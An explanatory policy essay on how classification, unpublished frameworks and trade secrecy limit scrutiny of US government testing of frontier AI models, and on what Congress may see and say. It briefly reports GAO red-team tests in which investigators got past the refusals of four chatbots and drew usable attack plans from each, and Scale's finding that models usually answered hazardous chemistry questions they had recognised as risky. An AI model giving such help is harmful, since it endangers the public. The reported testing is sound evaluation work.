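# How classification limits legislative and public scrutiny of claims about AI progress

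## What classification is and how it differs from other kinds of secrecy

Governments test frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and keep some of the results secret. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate committee that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He named General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press for *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

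Anyone who wanted to check Warner's statement would first have to find out which kind of secrecy applied. The best-known kind is classification, in which authorised officials mark government information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. Officials also withhold a lot of unclassified information, and companies withhold more. The rules for gaining access to each are quite different.

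### How officials classify information

American classification rests mostly on presidential orders, currently the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The most notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

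The order was still in force in August 2026. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees the classification system, cited it that month as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). He did not discuss amendments, so some clauses may have changed since Obama signed it.

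Under the 2009 text, four conditions have to hold before an official may classify something for the first time:

- The official has "original classification authority", meaning written permission to decide what is secret.
- The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
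- The official has reasonable grounds to expect that a leak would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A finding that a model can locate holes in military networks would easily qualify for classification, but a finding that it drafts better contracts than last year's model would not. The level depends on the damage expected from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified.

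The President, the Vice President, and the agency heads and officials whom the President designates hold original classification authority, and they can delegate it. Hundreds of military officials have it, according to an Air Force notice covered in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Air Force acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification in the same notice.

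Most classified documents, though, come from people without that authority. Anyone who summarises classified material, or who follows an agency's classification guide, carries the marking into the new document. This is called derivative classification. For 2017, ISOO reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. These figures are rough, and Harper notes that ISOO has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were so poor. A single line in a guide may therefore determine whether AI test results are classified. Once an official has written there that a certain type of benchmark score is Secret, every analyst who reports such a score has to mark it Secret, whether or not that particular score would help an enemy.

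The official also sets a date for the classification to end. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. Even ten years is a very long time in AI. A test result classified in June 2026 under the default would be declassified in June 2036.

### Who may see it, and who decides

A person ordinarily needs three things to see a classified item: a security clearance (a formal finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Someone in the executive branch must decide that the person needs that item for a lawful and authorised government function, so a clearance alone doesn't give access to any particular file. An Air Force engineer with a Top Secret clearance cannot read the NSA's classified AI results out of curiosity, and a university computer scientist without a clearance cannot read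 them even if her opinion would be useful. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, and the information stays classified.

The President's control over access does not depend on the executive order on classification. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not examine the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Thomas Egan had lost his job as a labourer at a submarine refit base after the Navy denied him one. Justice Blackmun wrote that the President's authority to classify and control access to national security information flows primarily from his role as Commander in Chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." He added that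 nobody has a "right" to a clearance.

The holding in Egan's case is narrower than that passage, which lawyers who favour exclusive presidential control like to quote. The Court decided what one statute allowed one board to review, and Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." That leaves Congress room to write its own access rules, though it has mostly legislated on peripheral matters, as with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

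The power to declassify follows the same lines. The official who classified an item can declassify it, as can a successor or supervisor with the same authority. The Director of National Intelligence can do so for intelligence matters after consulting the agency concerned. A president can move faster than these officials. In July 2026 Donald Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify whatever he wanted, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*. A former official warned that this could ruin cyber exploits and get people killed. An administration with that much freedom could publish an alarming AI result within a day, but it could also publish only the results that suit it and keep the rest classified.

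### What officials may not classify

Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. Basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security may not be classified either. An agency might have one of these prohibited motives if it had botched its own AI test, or if a score would make one company's model look worse than a rival's.

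Enforcing the list is harder, because people generally can't tell that information was classified for a bad reason unless they see it. People with authorised access may challenge a marking, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Members of the public may ask for a review of a document if they can describe it well enough for the agency to find it. Both kinds of dispute can be appealed to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials whose decisions bind the whole government unless the President overrules them. Thomas put its backlog at over 1,200 appeals in August 2026, more than half of which were there because an agency had missed its deadline. An official who knowingly or negligently overclassifies faces the same range of administrative sanctions as one who leaks. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so the executive branch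 is largely responsible for enforcing section 1.7 against itself.

The condition about government ownership matters more for AI than for most subjects because private companies build the models. The order gives no official the power to classify the results when Anthropic tests its own model for its own purposes, but if the NSA runs the test, the government has produced the results and can classify them. A company that tests a model for an agency under contract is in roughly the same position as the NSA. If it generates something that seems to need classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The rule is less clear for a company report that an agency only holds a copy of, because officials could argue that the copy is under government control.

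Nuclear research follows a different rule, because the Atomic Energy Act covers sensitive work that scientists do outside government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a reasonable precedent for a law classifying AI research. They also expect such a law to be hard to defend in court, because judges would probably see it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. The government can justify a prior restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

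### Four kinds of nondisclosure

News reports often confuse classification with other kinds of secrecy. An authorised official classifies information, and only the President or an official with declassification authority can declassify it. Employees and contractors who break the rules risk reprimand, suspension, dismissal or the loss of their clearance. Some disclosures are also crimes under the Espionage Act and related statutes.

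A second body of information is unclassified but withheld. Some of it is formally labeled controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material that requires safeguards and that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. The responsible agency applies the label and can remove it. Agencies set out the penalties for misuse, and in September 2026 ISOO told them to explain to contractors both those penalties and how to challenge a label, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026).

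Officials often keep a document secret by not publishing it, without classifying it. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026 and had still not released it weeks later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS called the framework "confidential" in the everyday sense, which is not evidence that it was classified as Confidential. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. The White House could end this secrecy by publishing the framework. An employee who leaked it first would normally be risking her job, and an outsider can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which has nine exemptions. The framework is easy to mistake for classified material because the June 2026 order behind it, Executive Order 14409, also tells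 agencies to build a process that is classified, the "classified benchmarking process" that Lennett (2026) quotes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Companies impose the third kind of secrecy. They treat training methods, unreleased models and internal test scores as trade secrets, and they bind employees and outside testers with nondisclosure agreements. They can waive this secrecy whenever they like, though they may need a partner's consent to reveal the partner's secrets. They enforce it by dismissing or suing people who break it. Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority can also face criminal charges under the Trade Secrets Act.

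A closed-door briefing is another form of secrecy, in which an agency, committee or company speaks to a private audience. The host sets the confidentiality terms and can relax them. Unless a committee rule or contract applies, the penalty for disclosing what was said is mostly social, in that the host stops contacting the guest. If the speaker uses classified material, only people with clearance may attend, and the full classification rules apply to what they hear.

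Outsiders sometimes cannot tell classification from other kinds of secrecy. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials added in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The discoveries could be unspecified because an official classified the details, because the companies regarded them as trade secrets, or because everyone involved agreed to keep quiet until engineers had fixed the problem.

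### Evaluations, urgency claims and checkable claims

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The testers choose a task, decide what tools, time and human help the model gets, run the test (preferably many times) and score the attempts by a rule they fixed beforehand. The score means little to a reader who doesn't know those choices. Warner spoke of Mythos breaking into systems. Reuters, in *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), relayed a weaker account that an unnamed official gave the Associated Press. In that account, the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different tasks, and a proper evaluation would score them separately.

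People cite evaluations to support urgency claims, which are statements that AI capabilities have reached, or will soon reach, a point that calls for quick action. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire made one in November 2026, when she said that Congress "must quickly take up and pass legislation" on AI safety threats. She relied on covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators picked four widely used AI platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted, including through refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past this resistance and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

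That finding is a checkable claim, meaning that people independent of the speaker can examine the evidence well enough to find the claim false. GAO withheld its prompts and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings, so nobody outside can repeat the exact test. But it published how it had chosen the platforms and assigned the scenarios, so another team could run a similar test on the same commercial products. The companies also had a chance to object. Anthropic pointed out that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and GAO agreed. None of this establishes that Hassan is right about legislation, which is a further judgment, but her critics have evidence they can examine.

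Warner's claim is not checkable in this sense because outsiders do not know which systems the testers chose, what access Mythos started with, or what counted as breaking in. He may have repeated Rudd's words exactly, and they may be accurate. But the unnamed official's version differs on the central point, and the public cannot tell which version is right.

Seven audiences have some use for a result like this one.

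| Audience | Who belongs to it | What a test result could help them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Executive branch bodies that test models or defend government systems | Which models need special handling, and which systems need repair |
| Developers | Companies that build frontier models | Whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards |
| Cleared legislators | Members of Congress who may receive the classified item in question | How to oversee and fund the agencies that run the tests |
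| Other legislators | The remaining members of Congress | How to vote on AI legislation |
| State regulators | State officials who apply state AI laws | Whether a developer has met its duties under those laws |
| Courts | Judges hearing disputes over AI or over access to records | Whether the facts support a party's case |
| Public | Voters, journalists, independent researchers and customers | Whom to believe, and what to ask of government and companies |

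## Who sees the results when the US government tests an AI model

Until June 2026 a small office in the Commerce Department was the government's main tester of frontier models. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A year later Trump ordered other agencies to set up a classified testing process, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

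### How CAISI tested models before the June order

CAISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed to hand it over. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The new agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. The ordinary version might refuse to write an intrusion tool, and the testers would then learn little about whether it could write one.

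Evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use tasks and data too sensitive for an ordinary network. Derivative classification applies to the write-up of such a test, so the government's score for a model built for the general public may be classified as Secret.

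Developers learned something about how their models did, because CAISI's work under the agreements with developers includes giving them feedback, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI and its superiors could decide whether to publish a result.

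CAISI seems to have left most of its evaluations unpublished. It had completed more than 40 by May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* says that the agency had run these evaluations, but some websites wrongly said it had published 40. In early June, NIST's list of CAISI news had entries for four model evaluations: two of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two joint tests with the UK's institute. The list is not a formal register, so CAISI may have published a few more. If four is about right, outsiders could read roughly one evaluation in ten.

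CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, which covered several of the company's leading models, in September 2025. The second, published in May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had tested that April. Readers could see which models the government had tested and what it had concluded. A university laboratory that doubted the findings on V4 Pro could also test the model itself, because V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run it. The laboratory could not do that with an unreleased American model whose safeguards the developer had removed for the government's testers.

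The office ran its two joint tests with the UK before Lutnick renamed it CAISI. Since then, every model evaluation on NIST's list has covered a Chinese company's models, so the public record has contained the least information about the companies giving CAISI early access.

A developer can publish government findings in a system card, the document that companies release with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Transformer observed in July 2026 that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found, but none from CAISI. Outside readers can't tell from the cards whether CAISI found nothing worth listing or someone decided to leave its findings out.

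### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a new testing process: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office (ONCD), and the Commerce Department acting through NIST's director. The section does not mention CAISI.

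Clause (a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump's order contains no number or definition, so outsiders can't tell from it which models are covered. The process is limited to cyber capabilities, so it doesn't include testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

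The NSA director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. This appears to include deciding whether a particular model meets the threshold, because clause (b) implies that someone will decide this and section 3 gives the job to no other official. The wording is slightly ambiguous, though, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about the threshold and, read strictly, could mean that the director only sets it.

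Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
- A developer may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

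The second part provides for access up to 30 days before the chosen partners receive the model, although news reports, such as one by CBS News, usually describe it as up to 30 days before release. The public release may come some time after the partners receive the model, so agencies could know what it can do considerably more than a month before the public can try it.

That access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, which appear to be meant mainly to protect the developer's property while officials have it. An unclassified result could therefore stay secret, because an official might need the company's consent to publish it.

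The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. A power company on the list would receive the model and could run any tests it liked, but the clause does not entitle it to the government's scores.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A developer can release a model without showing it to the NSA. But the clause applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer.

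Only one phrase in section 3 covers who receives the results. The departments are to build their process while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate." Trump did not name Congress, state regulators or the public as recipients, but he did not forbid agencies to share assessments with them, so their access depends on other laws and on officials' decisions.

Even developers and researchers have no guaranteed access to the results, because officials decide what is appropriate to share with them. "Researchers" could mean independent academics or the companies' own staff. Reading a classified assessment requires a clearance, so many of the engineers who built a model could not read the NSA's assessment of it unless an official first removed the protected details. Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government,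 so a developer that never received its own score could not sue under the order to get it.

Section 2 does mention state governments, as owners of computer networks that need defending. It directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities to obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A state's IT department might therefore use a model to look for security flaws in its own systems, while the order gives the state's AI regulator no way to obtain the federal assessment of that model.

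The same section sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A hospital could receive a patch for a vulnerability without learning which AI model found it or how long the model took. This is a sensible way to protect the hospital, but it gives nobody outside the agencies evidence about how fast AI is improving.

### The instruction to CAISI

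A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The sources identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

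Later events support the sources' main claim. Members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the center was still not publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). There is much less evidence about who gave the instruction and why. The reported reason, that officials wanted silence only until the new process was ready, does not easily explain why the pause continued after August, when the White House said that the framework was complete.

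Several departments were competing over AI testing at the time. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), which also relied on anonymous officials, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who was responsible for what. It said that in May Bessent was privately complaining that Cairncross had been too slow to deal with the risks Mythos posed to banks and infrastructure. The Journal described the June order as a win for both men, but some officials complained to the newspaper that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

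CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, lost two directors between April and July. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days into the job, a move that Transformer says people attributed partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In May the Commerce Department also took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which made it harder to find out which companies had agreed to testing.

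This doesn't prove that officials silenced CAISI to win a bureaucratic fight. They may have worried that public reports on cyber capabilities would help attackers, a concern that was growing, according to the Journal. Either way, the dispute affected what outsiders can see. NIST is a standards body that routinely publishes its work, while the NSA does most of its work in secret. When the lead on cyber testing moved towards the NSA, it became normal for results to go unpublished.

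CAISI's results may not have had much influence inside the government either. Its staff apparently tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the company took the model offline under the export controls. According to Transformer, the evaluation mattered little, and the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the President, including Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Outsiders can't read the evaluation to check whether the technical evidence supported the decision, so they have to rely on what the participants tell reporters.

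### The unpublished framework

The White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework, which sets out how developers and the government are to deal with each other, is unclassified, a distinction that other reports did not make. The White House still would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen it.

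OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a product, without government interference while they develop a model. The White House agreed. So three of the companies whose models the government would be testing helped shape rules that their smaller competitors cannot read. Meta and Nvidia joined them at a meeting with officials in August, but it isn't clear how much of the text those two have seen.

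The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which outsiders can most easily test for themselves. If so, the government's classified process covers only closed models, for which outsiders most need someone else's results.

The White House does not plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Five Democratic senators asked in August for a public framework, and the document has since become the subject of a lawsuit. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had also written to the White House asking for it.

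OpenAI's Astra is an example of how little outsiders can learn about a model's review. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra for review and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News. He had no duty to disclose even that. We don't know when the agencies got access, which tasks they set, how Astra scored, whether OpenAI has seen the scores, or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model.

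"Productive" could also describe almost any outcome. The agencies might have found nothing alarming, or something serious that OpenAI then fixed, and a customer deciding whether to buy access to Astra would want to know which. Campus Technology points out that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or how one model compares with another.

### What still came out

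In July, CAISI still released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The June instruction therefore either had exceptions or did not cover CAISI's work with a foreign partner, which the White House cannot order to keep quiet. Outsiders can also download Kimi K3 and repeat the tests, as they can with the DeepSeek models. The assessment is not evidence that CAISI had resumed reporting on American models.

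In October, Scale AI, a private company that builds evaluations, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

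DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The researchers also found that even when a model recognised a question as risky, it usually answered anyway.

Scale keeps the test data from general circulation because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without being any better at chemistry. It still published the number of questions, the subject matter and the overall results, even though misuse of chemistry could kill people. Nobody outside government has that much information about the classified cyber benchmark. This suggests that an agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish what it learned from them, at least in chemistry. Cyber tests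 may be harder to handle this way if the tasks involve real weaknesses in government networks.

The covert tests that Senator Hassan cited also produced public results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran them on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Because GAO used products already on sale, it did not need an access agreement like those CAISI signs. But it could test the models only with their safeguards in place, and its results did not cover models the companies had not released.

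### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that he called "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, including in cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and to commission independent outside assessments. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that board-level committees are to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the arrangement was meant to reassure the public, but sending a report to a company's own board does not give the public or Congress access to it.

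The companies also have a good deal of control over outside evaluators because they can limit an evaluator's access or stop using it, the Associated Press noted in the longer version of its November story, which La Nación ran. The administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises. In the same story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if companies test themselves and hire their own evaluators.

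Little of this was in operation by early December. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that, after a meeting with officials, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that the committee overseeing the work was due to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord may eventually produce more evidence about frontier models, but it is not yet clear whether anyone outside the companies will be able to read it.

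In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about advanced AI, and it will also review how companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That puts its deadline around the beginning of February 2027. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and of the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy.

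He may be right, though the appointments are only indirect evidence. Clayton can also declassify intelligence, so he is better placed than a Commerce official would be to release some of the results. By early December, neither Clayton nor the White House had announced anything that gave legislators, state regulators or the public a new right to see them.

CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press for the story in ABC News. Critics feared that the White House would soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought the attention might bring the center more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Because the center was not publishing its findings, outsiders could not compare those from before and after the request to see which side was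 right.

By early December 2026, access to the outputs of the classified process looked like this:

| Output | Agencies running the process | Developers | Congress | State regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Yes, for cleared staff who need them | Unknown | Unknown; no right under the order | No route under the order | No; classified |
| Scores | Yes, for cleared staff who need them | Where officials think it appropriate; unknown in practice | Unknown; no right under the order | No route under the order | None released |
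| Threshold | Yes; the NSA director determines it | Unknown | Unknown; no right under the order | No route under the order | No; classified |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | Yes; the NSA director decides | Probably, for their own models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown whether any model has one |
| Participants | Yes | Each knows about itself | Unknown | Unknown | Only if a company says so, as OpenAI did |
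| Framework text | Yes | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft; others unknown | Unknown; five senators asked for a public version | Unknown | Not released, though unclassified |

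## What members of Congress are allowed to see and say

Members of Congress are eligible to receive classified information because they were elected, and they don't need a security clearance or background investigation. But eligibility doesn't entitle them to any particular document. A member who wants the NSA's score for a frontier model, for example, has to get it from an agency or from a committee that already holds it, and either may refuse.

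### Who in Congress receives classified information

Most classified information in Congress comes from the executive branch, and Congress can find it hard to obtain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*. By law, the President must generally keep the intelligence committees of both chambers informed of covert actions, and similar duties apply to other intelligence activities. It is unclear whether these duties cover a classified AI benchmark. The NSA defends government networks as well as gathering foreign intelligence, so officials could argue that testing a commercial model is network defence rather than an intelligence activity.

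Committee jurisdiction narrows access further. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 to oversee agencies including the NSA and the CIA. The founding resolution, S. Res. 400 (printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*), gave it 15 members. The agencies that share AI testing under Executive Order 14409 answer to different committees, and CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, answers to still others. S. Res. 400 preserves other committees' right to "full and prompt access" to intelligence that bears on their own work, so senators who oversee the Commerce Department can argue that they should see the test results. A single Senate committee for AI might simplify oversight, but lawmakers had not decided whether to create one by early December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*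 (2026).

Suppose a member of the House Science Committee wants to read the NSA's assessment of a model, and the House Intelligence Committee has a copy. She has to ask the Intelligence Committee's chair, who decides after consulting the senior member of the other party. The chair may give her the whole document, part of it, a briefing about it, or nothing. The committee also decides whether she may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and the executive branch can ask it to limit her access. She must follow the Intelligence Committee's rules for protecting whatever she learns.

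The House Armed Services Committee has looser rules, which give access to any House member who has a need to know and asks to review the material. A member's chance of reading an AI test result may therefore depend on which committee received it.

Since 1995 every House member has had to swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. The Senate doesn't require senators to take such an oath, though its cleared staff must sign nondisclosure agreements.

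Members usually read sensitive documents in a secure room. House offices may keep Top Secret material only in a certified secure facility. Senators may not keep it in their personal offices or discuss anything above Secret there. Notes that repeat classified facts are also classified, so even a member who is allowed to take notes can't carry them back to an ordinary desk. To draw on the documents in a speech, she must work from memory and leave out the classified details.

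### The Gang of Eight and cleared staff

Under a 1980 law, the President may limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that he must give his reasons in writing. Within 180 days, he must either give both full committees access to the notification or explain to all their members why he still needs to restrict it.

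This law doesn't authorise officials to confine AI test results to eight people, because a benchmark score is not a covert action. Officials might still brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, an informal arrangement called the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes these briefings as generally oral and concerned with sensitive activities other than covert action, mainly intelligence collection. No statute provides for them. In May 2026 Warner, the vice chair of the Senate committee, told Politico that General Rudd had briefed him and the chair, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. Warner and Cotton are the Gang of Four's two Senate members, but it isn't clear whether Rudd treated the session as a formal notification or whether the rest of the committee received the same briefing.

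Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members who received Gang of Eight briefings could not take notes, consult their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, citing the Congressional Research Service, points out that the bar on talking to colleagues seems to be more a convention than a binding rule. These members may therefore have had more freedom to talk to colleagues than they used.

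The limits on staff are firmer. Each House member may have two cleared personal aides, but neither can have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence that agencies protect with extra controls, often because it could reveal how they obtained it. If the NSA put its AI scores in that category, no representative's personal staff could read them. Each senator may have two cleared personal aides, plus a cleared fellow on loan from an agency and a cleared system administrator. Senators on certain committees, including Armed Services and Homeland Security, get a third aide, and any senator may ask the majority or minority leader to waive the limits. Committee chairs decide which committee positions need clearances.

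### What a briefed member may say

The Constitution protects members who reveal secrets as part of their legislative work. Its Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning them "in any other Place" about a speech or debate in either chamber, so prosecutors can't charge a senator for reading a classified test result on the Senate floor. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in June 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause covered what he did at the meeting, but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. A member who revealed a classified score in a television interview would probably not be protected either.

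The Speech or Debate Clause doesn't protect members from discipline by their own chamber. The ethics committees of both chambers can investigate leaks of intelligence, and each chamber can punish its members or, by a two-thirds vote, expel them. S. Res. 400 bars members of the Senate Intelligence Committee from disclosing protected information before the committee has voted on whether to disclose it.

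Section 8 of the resolution does give the committee a lawful way to publish a secret over the President's objection. It now works like this, according to Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on a blog about congressional law, and the text of the resolution:

1. Any member of the committee may ask for a vote, which the committee must hold within five days.
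2. The committee votes on whether disclosure would serve the public interest. If it votes yes, and the executive branch supplied the classified information and wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't, the committee may publish.
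4. If he does object, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the matter to the full Senate. Nobody has to refer it, and there is no deadline for doing so.
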